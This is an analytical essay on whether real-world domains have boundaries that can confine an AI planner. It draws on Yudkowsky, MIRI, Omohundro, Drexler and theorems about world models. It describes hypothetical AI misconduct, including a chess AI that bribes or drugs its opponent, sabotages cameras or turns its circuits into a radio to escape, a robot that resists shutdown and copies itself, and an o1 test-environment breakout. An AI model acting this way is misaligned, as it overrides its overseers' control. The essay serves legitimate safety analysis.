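# Whether real-world task domains have boundaries that can confine what an AI planner steers

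## What it would mean for a domain to have a boundary

In artificial intelligence, a domain is a field of tasks, such as chess, molecular biology or software engineering, together with its objects, actions and standards of success. Some researchers hope that a very capable AI could be safe if it worked in only one domain. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on whether domains have boundaries. For example, it is unclear whether an AI could be superhuman at designing proteins without affecting anything else.

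Protein design is a fair first case because machines are already good at it. *SeedProteo* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes a model that generates new proteins down to the individual atom, including "binders", which are shaped to grip a chosen target molecule. When the group tested designs in the laboratory against two targets of medical interest, 70 to 80 per cent of the designs worked. The model's task is to return designs. It does not negotiate with suppliers or lobby regulators, and its task refers to neither.

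Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an intelligence with a deep enough understanding of biochemistry could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes. The reviewer in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* thinks it is probably not that simple.

Some of this disagreement arises because "no bearing on" can mean several things. It could mean that the AI knows nothing about the world beyond proteins, that it has no means of acting there, that it would gain nothing by acting there, or that it leaves the rest of the world unchanged. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and explaining how requires a rough account of what the AI does when it works.

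### Predicting and steering

A planner is a system that predicts what its possible actions or outputs will lead to and chooses the one whose predicted outcome it ranks highest. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this reasoning "consequentialist", in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory. The planner's world model is the part that predicts how its surroundings behave and respond to its actions. For a chess program, the world model is little more than the rules and some estimate of the opponent's replies. Outcome-steering means choosing actions because they make a particular state of the world more likely.

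Some behaviour that looks purposeful falls outside the definition. Arbital's example is a program that learns the video game Pong by trial and error. The program may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves, and may just repeat whatever won last time, which works as long as Pong stays the same.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Predictions can be judged by an objective standard, but the destinations that steering aims for cannot.

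Suppose an AI's model gives a probability of 0.8 to a blue sky. If its trainers score it by the probability it reported for the true outcome, it does best by reporting 1 for blue, which scores 0.8 on average, while reporting its actual estimate scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which omits the second term, but the ranking is the same.) If the trainers use the logarithm of the probability instead, the average score for reporting q is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares no other rule has both properties. So two good predictors with the same information make similar predictions, because there is one standard for scoring them and one reality to score them against.

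Skill at steering does not determine the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and aim at opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory, which implies, roughly, that an agent pursuing some outcomes over others is either wasteful or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. The utility function is a set of numbers that determine how the agent trades one outcome against another. Evidence can correct the agent's probabilities but not its utility function.

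In a real machine, prediction and planning mix. Predicting the physical world well may require experiments, and experiments require planning. For example, someone who finds halfway through an experiment that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to revise the plan. For that reason, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence by merging understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts a commute without driving the car. This is a fair warning about definitions, because calling a system intelligent does not establish whether it steers, or over what. The objection is less effective against the distinction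 between predicting and steering, because Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to quite narrow things. They credit the stock market with predicting company prices and the chess program Stockfish with steering chessboards.

### Four places for a boundary

To say where a boundary might lie, we can divide the state of the world into *d*, everything inside the domain, and *w*, everything else. The planner has a set *A* of available actions, a world model *P* that gives the probability of each state after each action, and a utility function *U*. It takes the action in *A* with the highest expected value of *U*, computed using *P*.

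A knowledge boundary limits what the planner represents. *P* describes *d* and has no variables for *w*. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz suggests such a boundary for drug research, where the training data need not include the knowledge of politics or society that would help a system get out of its domain.

An action boundary limits what the planner can do, so that *A* contains only actions inside *d*. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions an extreme version for oracles (AIs that only answer questions), which restricts the oracle's options so drastically that the domain becomes strategically narrow from the oracle's perspective.

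A goal boundary limits which states of the world count towards success. The score *U* depends only on the domain's state *d*, so two worlds that differ only in the outside state *w* get the same score. But if *d* itself depends on *w*, changing *w* can raise *U*, so a planner that places no value on the outside world may still have a reason to interfere with it.

An effect boundary limits what actually changes because of the planner. If *w* lies outside it, *w* turns out the same, or nearly so, whichever action the planner takes. Unlike knowledge, action and goal boundaries, which are facts about the planner and its controls, an effect boundary is a fact about the world, and the planner's model may get it wrong or leave it out. A system that doesn't represent *w* can't foresee its effects on *w*, but it can still have them. Google Maps doesn't control drivers, but those who follow its advice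 change the traffic.

Mateusz focuses on effects. His "Bounded AI" may have large effects, provided that they stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints even there. For any system, he asks how far its effects could spread and whether people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. He wants tighter limits outside, where people have less control over what happens. In his examples, though, he mostly limits what the system knows and does. His laboratory assistant may read the literature, search for drug candidates and test them on cultured tissue. It may not have a good model of human psychology or the computing skill to copy itself elsewhere, and somebody else has to approve each experiment for safety before it runs. He is using knowledge and action boundaries to maintain an effect boundary, which works only to the extent that the system's ignorance and the controls on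 it cover the routes by which effects could spread.

### Chess on paper and chess in a room

Chess shows how the four can differ, because "chess" can mean either an abstract game, which is a set of positions with rules for getting from one to the next, or an event where someone sits across a table from an opponent.

| Boundary | The abstract game | A game in a room against a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
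| Knowledge | The rules and the position are enough | The opponent's habits, nerves and tiredness are useful too |
| Action | Legal moves | Anything the player is able to do in the room |
| Goal | Checkmate | Whatever counts as winning: the position, the arbiter's record, the prize |
| Effect | A new position | The opponent's mood and rating, the prize money, the next round |

There is good evidence that chess, as an abstract game, requires no knowledge of people. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts that DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in 2017 without studying any human games and, after less than a day of training, decisively beat Stockfish, then the strongest program. AlphaZero did not need psychology because the score it trained on did not depend on it.

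When the game is played in a real room, every row of the table becomes open-ended. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a real game includes annoying the opponent and bribing the referees. All of these can serve a goal that is entirely about the board, so limiting the goal to the board doesn't limit the planner's actions to it. The goal can also extend beyond the board. Arbital traces a chain of consequences from a chess move to a won game, a won tournament, prize money, a rented car and a carton of milk from the supermarket, and describes the ability to plan across such jumps as a critical part of human intelligence. A domain's openness has little to do with how hard the game is. The entry *rich domain* orders domains from narrow to open and places real-world noughts and crosses closer to the open end than abstract Go.

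Stockfish could also run on a laptop in that same room. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it drives the game towards checkmate whatever the human tries, short of turning it off. Stockfish can't respond to someone closing the lid, because that isn't a move it can represent. Its knowledge, actions and goal are all limited to the board, even though the room is open. Its effects reach beyond the board, since the person opposite really loses and may lose money. So three of the boundaries come from Stockfish itself, and the open setting removes only the fourth, the one on effects. A general-purpose planner with the same instruction to win, the same laptop and a way of talking to the opponent would not be confined to the board in this way.

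The abstract game is closed because its inventors made it so. AI researchers have built closed worlds too. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU took commands and answered questions about a "micro-world" of blocks and pyramids on a screen. In a 1998 lecture, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled the optimism at the time that researchers could duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. The assumption was that enough closed worlds would add up to the open one. Dreyfus then described the problems that surfaced.

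### What depends on it

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns strategies that would help with almost any goal, such as resisting shutdown, building further agents or deceiving the programmers. Arbital says these strategies arise when an AI, to some degree, both chooses actions by their consequences and understands the relevant domains. The planner above has a reason to influence a person only if that person appears in its world model, some available action can reach them, and reaching them raises the expected score. If boundaries between domains hold, capability can grow in one field without giving the planner reasons to influence people or gather resources elsewhere. For example, an AI that designs proteins could become much better at its work without gaining a reason to deceive a laboratory manager, just as Stockfish has no reason to deceive a chess arbiter.

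If domain boundaries fail to confine a planner, the outlook is that of Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Soares argues that reaching a distant target in a large and surprising world takes a system that keeps returning to its target whatever gets in the way, and that such a system will treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle. He grants that chess programs already show this persistence on a small scale, since they steer the board to checkmate however the opponent moves. But in chess, all the obstacles are on the board. The two pictures of a protein-designing AI differ on whether the obstacles to designing a useful protein are all in the chemistry or whether some are in budgets and hospitals.

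Whether domains have boundaries also affects how strong human defences would be. An essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory points out that people in any contest with AI systems would have their own AI tools, such as code-completion engines and optimisers for protein folding. The essay therefore distinguishes systems with only short-term goals from systems that plan their own long-term strategies. Powerful systems with short-term goals add to what people can do, provided that they remain tools as they improve.

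### Three answers

One answer is that no real domain is closed. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich when it has too many possible strategies for us to search for the best ones, and we cannot easily rule out surprises from what we know of how it works. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know, because most real things are entangled with many others.

Another view is that domains are closed enough for practical purposes. *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's essay against building superintelligence, observes that a top chess program makes moves nobody could predict but generally won't do anything except play chess. It says the scope of narrow AI in general is similarly predictable. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a powerful system that is already bounded and useful.

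The remaining answer is that boundaries come from how people set a task rather than from nature. K. Eric Drexler, whose report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed AI services in place of a single general agent, argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that the drive to gather resources depends on design choices and task structures. He says an assignment with a fixed scope and budget does not produce that drive. On this view, whether molecular biology is open or closed depends on what someone asks for, and a request for a self-contained output, such as a formal proof, differs in kind from a request to cure a patient.

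## The argument that no real-world domain is closed

The view that no real domain is closed often comes as a list of examples. Written out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. Success in a real domain depends on things outside it.
2. A good enough planner represents whatever its success depends on.
3. Those things depend on further things, with no natural stopping point.
4. So a good enough planner models the whole world.
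5. Whatever a planner can model and affect, it has reason to steer.

Strictly, (4) is a conclusion from the three claims before it. All the claims are about what the planner knows except premise 5, which is about how it behaves.

For example, most hospital MRI scanners use liquid helium to cool their magnets. Helium comes mainly from natural gas fields, whose output depends on energy prices and export rules. A planner tasked with scanning more patients could therefore do better by predicting a helium shortage. It might then have reason to stockpile helium or lobby an energy ministry, even though its task was medical.

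The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) makes a similar argument about medicine as a whole. It describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world" and concludes that an AI can't get arbitrarily better at reasoning about medicine without starting to infer what that world is like.

### Rich domains and the physical chess game

In his version of the argument, Yudkowsky defines a rich domain relative to human intelligence, as one with too many strategies for us to search and no easy way for us to rule out surprises. Abstract noughts and crosses isn't rich, because a person can work through the whole game. Abstract chess is far too large for that, but its rules still set some absolute limits. For example, no sequence of legal moves can get a bishop from a white square to a black one, or take money out of the opponent's bank account.

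In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) introduces a companion term, calling an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which the agent uses facts we don't know. For example, people in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do the same.

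His working version of the claim that almost all real-world domains are rich is about probability. He proposes that we give at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable to any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of an oracle that only reports whether statements are provable from the standard axioms of set theory. Someone could accept this and still think that a given boundary will probably hold.

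His list of ways to win a physical game of chess illustrates how hard it is to set limits. Besides annoying the opponent and bribing the referees, the player could choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, or try to induce a lapse of memory. It could offer the opponent sweets, or easy wins in later games. It could drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. It could make badly designed circuits act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent there. Or it could achieve whatever the win was meant to achieve in a completely different way.

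These strategies cross different boundaries. Fooling the opponent requires knowledge from outside the game, but the action itself is a legal move. Bribery requires money and a way to talk to people. Getting the prize another way makes sense only for a player whose goal is the prize. Any particular chess machine could use at most some of these strategies, and Stockfish could use none of them.

### The pebble and the moon

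Physics links everything to everything else, so if any causal link were enough to open a domain, every domain would trivially be open. Yudkowsky qualifies the argument to account for this. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the moon, but this link seems useless to an AI, because the AI presumably can't isolate any effect it could control.

The effect is small. Raising a 100-gram pebble by ten metres changes its pull on the moon by about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ metres per second squared, and the Earth's recoil cancels nearly all of that. But weather is chaotic, so a bird taking off today may make the difference between a storm and a calm day next month. No planner could use this, because it couldn't tell which take-off leads to which weather.

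This makes the earlier condition for influencing a person more exact. The planner has a reason to interfere with the outside state *w* only if, according to its model *P*, some available action changes the probabilities of outside states, and that change raises the expected value of its score *U* by more than the interference otherwise lowers it. The bird doesn't meet this condition because *P*'s forecast is the same whether or not the bird takes off.

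Passing the test can depend on ordinary details. Suppose a chess player expects to win 70 per cent of games by playing normally, and could raise this to 72 per cent by annoying the opponent, at a 5 per cent risk that the arbiter declares the game lost. Annoying the opponent then wins 0.95 × 0.72 = 68.4 per cent of games, so a player who cares only about winning doesn't do it. If the arbiter is less watchful and the risk is 2 per cent, the figure rises to 70.6 per cent, and the player has a reason to annoy the opponent even though chess itself hasn't changed.

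People can also be wrong about which links are uncontrollable. Yudkowsky mentions an old experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, had to produce a clock circuit and formed transistors into a radio to do it. The experiment is awkward for both sides. It shows that a search can exploit a physical link its designers never considered, but the algorithm had no model of radio waves, so the result is no evidence that exploiting the outside world requires representing it.

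### Testing the first four premises

Premise 1, that success depends on things outside the domain, is true of almost any task that aims at a result in the world. It is false of abstract chess and of a formal proof, which is correct or incorrect regardless of what happens elsewhere. Even where the premise is true, it establishes little, because "depends on" covers the electricity supply and the oxygen in the room.

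That causes trouble for premise 2, that a good enough planner represents whatever its success depends on. A chess player depends on oxygen but doesn't think about it, because the oxygen doesn't vary. Even a factor that does vary may be irrelevant to the choice. If it rains on every route to the tournament, the rain makes the journey worse without changing which route is best. Decision theorists would say that information about the rain has no value here, since no forecast would change the decision. So the planner needs to represent only those factors that could change what it should do. (Several theorems address how much that must include, and deciding which factors are relevant can itself be difficult.)

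Some factors that the planner can't control pass this weaker test. Nobody can stop a frost, but a farmer who foresees one will harvest earlier. The condition in the pebble example therefore limits what a planner has reason to steer, but a planner may have good reason to model much more.

Even if premise 2 is false, a planner may learn about the outside from traces of it in its data. MIRI points out that papers in biology and physics mention the wider world, and that their details reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. As a remedy, it suggests having a weak AI read the medical literature and extract only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts, without material on human psychology, programming or the existence of a larger world. MIRI expects this to delay the problem rather than solve it, since a large and capable enough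 AI could still infer a good deal from the narrower data. This seems a better argument against a knowledge boundary than premise 2, because it requires only that the AI can recover the outside knowledge, not that the knowledge is useful for the task.

Premise 3, that the dependencies have no natural stopping point, is true in the sense that causes have further causes, but it doesn't follow that those further causes keep making a difference. In a rough model, each factor depends on *b* further factors, each of which passes on a fraction *r* of its own variation. The combined influence of everything *n* steps away is then at most proportional to (*br*)ⁿ. If a tenth of the variation is passed on, the total halves with every step when each factor depends on five others (*br* = 0.5) and doubles when it depends on twenty (*br* = 2). The planner can stop after a few steps and lose little in the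 first case but not in the second, even though no single distant factor matters much. Which case a real domain resembles is an empirical question that the existence of further causes doesn't settle.

The planner can often shorten the chain too. The hospital planner could represent the helium market by a price and a delivery date, and leave the gas fields to the helium suppliers. That works until something happens that the price doesn't reflect, such as an unexpected export ban.

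Taken literally, (4) is impossible, because a planner is a small part of the world and can't contain a complete model of it. The charitable reading is that a planner that keeps improving ends up with a broad model, detailed in some places and crude in others. MIRI's wording is closer to this reading, since MIRI writes that an AI can't get "arbitrarily" better at medicine without reasoning about the larger world. That claim is about the limit, and it leaves open how good an AI could get at medicine without that reasoning.

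### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the argument may be accepting quite different things.

| Conclusion | Content | Premises it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Some outside factors matter to success | Premise 1 |
| Middle | Nobody can fix in advance a boundary beyond which nothing will matter | Premise 1, with premise 3 read as a claim about what people can foresee |
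| Strong | The planner must model everything | Premises 1, 2 and 3, all without exceptions |

The weak conclusion is hard to deny, and few people who hope for bounded AI would try. A drug designer needs to know something about patients, but that is no reason to expect it to study the stock market.

The strong conclusion fails for the reasons above. Yudkowsky doesn't appear to hold it either, since he gives the pebble as an example of something a planner can ignore.

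His definitions support the middle conclusion. It requires only that a planner might notice useful links that people have missed, which is a much weaker assumption than premise 2. The air conditioner and the accidental radio are examples of how this could happen. The conclusion also depends on who draws the boundary, because a domain is rich only relative to our ability to search it.

*Omni Test*, an entry on the same Arbital site, proposes a rule for designers facing this kind of uncertainty. They should ask whether their AI would do harm if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would, they should treat that as a bug, even if they are confident that the real system will never be so powerful. The entry compares this to rocket software that would blow up the engines during a rare alignment of four planets. NASA would fix the software without first checking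 whether the alignment was due. The entry still allows physical barriers, such as a cage that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defence.

This is sensible advice for anyone whose design would otherwise rest on a guess about what the AI can't work out, but it doesn't show that such guesses are usually wrong. The middle conclusion also doesn't cover a system whose designers have limited its actions to a list they can check in full. Yudkowsky makes this exception himself, for his provability oracle. He warns in *Cognitive uncontainability*, though, that even a machine that plays noughts and crosses runs on hardware in the real world, and is contained only as long as it can't make its transistors act as a radio.

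### From modelling to steering

Even a planner that modelled the whole world would be dangerous only if premise 5 were also true. The classic example comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot would develop subgoals of getting more computing power, which it needs to run its algorithms, and more money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors.

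Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, rejects this argument as confused. The post argues that a chess program's designers define its search space, the game of chess, and that the program's goal has meaning only within that space. More computing power lets the program search the space better, but it can't lead to strategies outside the space, because the goal doesn't apply to them. To the reply that a program could have a wider search space, the post answers that this begs the question. Its example is a military drone that can identify and kill people and is then taught chess. It would be no surprise if the drone killed its opponent, because killing was already in its search space.

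The objection works against the claim that an ordinary chess program would turn into Omohundro's robot if it ran on a big enough computer, but not against the robot itself. A robot that can spend money and knows something about what tutors do already has the wider search space, and even according to the blog post, such a machine would find the tactics that Omohundro describes. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of machine people will build.

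It also shows that premise 5 leaves out a condition. Even a planner with the knowledge and power to steer things outside its domain has a reason to do so only if the expected value of *U* depends on them. Suppose that a planner has a perfect model of everything outside its domain and can change any of it. If the expected value of *U* is the same whatever the outside is like, the planner gains nothing by changing it, and even the slightest drawback is a reason not to.

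A goal about the domain alone can still give a planner reason to influence things outside it if outside events can alter the domain, as when a bribed referee changes the result of a chess game. A program scored only on how well it predicts missing words in existing books may have to learn a great deal about people. But influencing people alive today would not change what those books say, so the program has no reason within that task to manipulate anyone. It would have a reason if its score depended on predicting tomorrow's newspapers, because the people it influenced could change what gets printed.

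With this repair, premise 5 is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task was narrow, but an obstacle to completing it lay outside the area where the model was supposed to work, and the model was able to get there. It needed to know something about the computer system around it but nothing about medicine, money or politics, so the case supports premise 5 without supporting (4).

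### Beating the experts and doing the best possible

Premises 2 and 4 both depend on the words "good enough", which could mean better than human experts or as good as anything could be. A chess player who already wins 99.9 per cent of games on the board can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point from bribing referees. This player can ignore the referees if the aim is to beat every human, but still has a reason to bribe them if the aim is the highest possible chance of winning.

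So far, machines have often beaten experts without modelling much of the world. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, recorded in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that systems much less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and DOTA, and protein folding. He thought the trend would continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

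Yudkowsky replied that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He was less comfortable with an AI designing nanomachinery that could be made by factories built by proteins. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and said it was no coincidence that only the second could change the world's strategic situation. This is a significant concession, because it means that a great intellectual achievement can be possible without dangerous generality and that the argument applies with full force only to some problems. Defenders of the argument also need to say which problems those are before anybody has solved them.

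Ngo's record also has a weakness, because his examples were systems built for a single task and developers no longer build only such systems. MIRI notes that current AIs learn programming, psychology and much else together, as part of learning about the world in general. A narrow system may be enough for protein folding, but the system people use for the next problem may not be narrow.

MIRI's position on medicine is more moderate than the five premises suggest. It thinks that an AI trained only on extracted medical facts could perhaps produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before the first warning sign appeared. It also guesses that programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. MIRI still opposes trying such a project, which it considers extremely dangerous and would trust only a handful of people to run.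 But its objection here is largely about whether people would stop in time, which assumes that the AI could make useful progress before they should stop.

The best defence of the argument is that people won't settle for systems that only advise. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that competition favours systems that act. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, and a rival can do better by removing the human. Customers also prefer results to advice, and would rather be at their destination than have good directions to it.

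The essay's other reason is that agents are better suited than tools to hard problems. An agent can choose just to give answers, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It can also choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think. According to the essay, there are many layers between an algorithm and its environment, with no sharp boundary, and an algorithm that can model and control more of these layers can do more.

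*Tools want to become agents* applies this to a system that only writes plans. If somebody asks the system for the best plan they can carry out with their money, energy and influence, the system itself is one of their most useful resources, so a plan that leaves it out is unlikely to be the best. Asking for the best plan therefore widens the task, even though nobody gave the system any new powers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that AI companies are already making their systems more agentic because users want this and investors are excited about it.

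This reply gives good reason to expect increasingly autonomous systems, but weaker reason to expect that they will need an increasingly wide view of the world. Many of the choices in the Gwern.net essay are internal to the machine, such as which part of an image to examine more closely, and give it no reason to model people. The essay's own history of "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as teams, illustrates the difference. The human partners contributed less as the programs improved, and from around 2007 victories increasingly came from mistakes by the humans on the other side. Competition had made the human partner a liability, but after years of intense pressure to win, the programs that took over still only played chess, because the contest was about moves on a board.

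Competition makes systems better at whatever their owners compete on. If they compete on the quality of chess moves, the best possible program can consider only the game. A company that sells cancer treatments competes on trial results, regulatory approvals, prices and the confidence of doctors, and a planner tasked with helping it compete as well as possible would have reason to consider all of them.

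## What theorems say about how much a planner must model

Since 1970, researchers have proved several theorems that resemble premise 2 of the argument against boundaries, the claim that a good enough planner represents whatever its success depends on. The theorems show that some kinds of competence require a model. But each starts from a fixed list of things the model could represent, and people who argue about domain boundaries disagree about what belongs on that list.

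"World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for learned simulators and video generators, among other things. It adds that even a policy, the rule that gives the planner's action in each situation, can be seen as containing a model implicitly. The recent theorems are about implicit models. They show that someone could work out how the world behaves by studying the planner's choices, even if the planner has no separate part for making predictions.

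### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a system that is in each state *s* with a fixed probability and a regulator that makes a response *r*, which together produce an outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcome, H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves this always makes the same response to a given state, so *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

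To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes uses one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore get the same outcome from every response it uses in a given state, so it can use just one of them without raising the entropy.

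Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states as seen through the function *h*. But *h* can be constant. A bolt that holds a door shut in any wind produces a perfectly predictable outcome by doing the same thing every time, so it counts as a model of the wind under this definition. Low entropy also doesn't mean success in the ordinary sense, since a pilot who crashes every flight has predictable outcomes too.

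*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post that proposes a stronger version of the theorem, says the slogan is false if "making a model" has its usual meaning. The proof shows only that the regulator behaves like one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. Conant and Ashby allow that other optimal regulators may not be models, though they say these will be needlessly complicated. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Its own theorem is about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully, not about what is inside the agent.

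### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024) present their result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their environment consists of a set of variables, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its causes. An agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision, and its score *U* depends on the decision and the environment. The environment then changes, for example because someone fixes one variable or adds noise to another. The agent knows what changed and must decide well without retraining. Its regret δ is how far its expected score falls below the best possible.

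In almost all environments, if the agent has zero regret after every such change and after every random mixture of changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence *U*. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links.

A simple case shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose an inspector labels factory parts as sound or faulty without testing them, and scores a point for each correct label. An experimenter replaces a random fraction *q* of the parts with faulty ones and tells the inspector *q*. If a fraction *p* was faulty originally, the fraction now faulty is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and the best inspector switches from "sound" to "faulty" when this passes one half. If that inspector switches at *q* = 0.375,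 we can infer that *p* is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The proof uses many such switches to recover the whole graph.

For the hospital planner that wants to scan more patients, "all the variables that influence *U*" include the gas fields that supply helium. But the theorem doesn't prove premise 2, because it assumes that the agent copes with changes to every one of these variables. A planner that would still do well after any known change to the gas fields must have learned how they affect scanning. If it does well only while the gas fields operate as usual, the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer changes to need less causal knowledge.

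The words "almost all" also allow for an exception. The agent can ignore a variable that affects only how widely another one varies, as long as the expected score stays the same. Richens and Everitt treat such cases as rare coincidences.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision can't affect the score by changing the environment. The theorem therefore covers a doctor who sorts patients by risk but not one who treats them, and it excludes steering outcomes altogether. Richens and Everitt expect that others can remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions act through the environment.

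### Recovering a model from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers environments in which actions do change the world. The environment has a finite set of states *S*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent can see the state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

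A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. One sequence might be cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent.

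To find out how often action *a* in state *s* leads to *s*′, an experimenter can give the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try *a* in *s* ten times, returning to *s* between tries. It achieves the first goal if at most *r* of the tries lead to *s*′, and the second if more than *r* do. Its first action commits it to one of them.

If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38 per cent and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than" when *r* is 2 and on "at most" when *r* is 3. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35, without looking inside the agent. More tries would narrow the range.

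The theorem puts a limit on the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with probability 0.5, the limits are:

| Depth of goals | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best (δ = 0.1) | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often (δ = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent must have a more accurate model if it is more competent or its goals are longer. An agent that does quite badly at very long goals must have about as accurate a model as one that does well at goals a tenth as long.

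The formula allows much larger relative errors for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so it could treat the event as impossible. An unexpected ban on helium exports might be such an event.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

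By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only one step ahead can be perfect without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal at once, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 51 and 49 per cent. The exact probabilities matter when an agent has to compare, say, three attempts at a risky shortcut with one long safe route. A one-step agent may still have a detailed model, but it doesn't need one to be competent.

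Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose at random. For random choices, the proof needs δ below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that picks between the two goals by tossing a coin wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing the probability in question.

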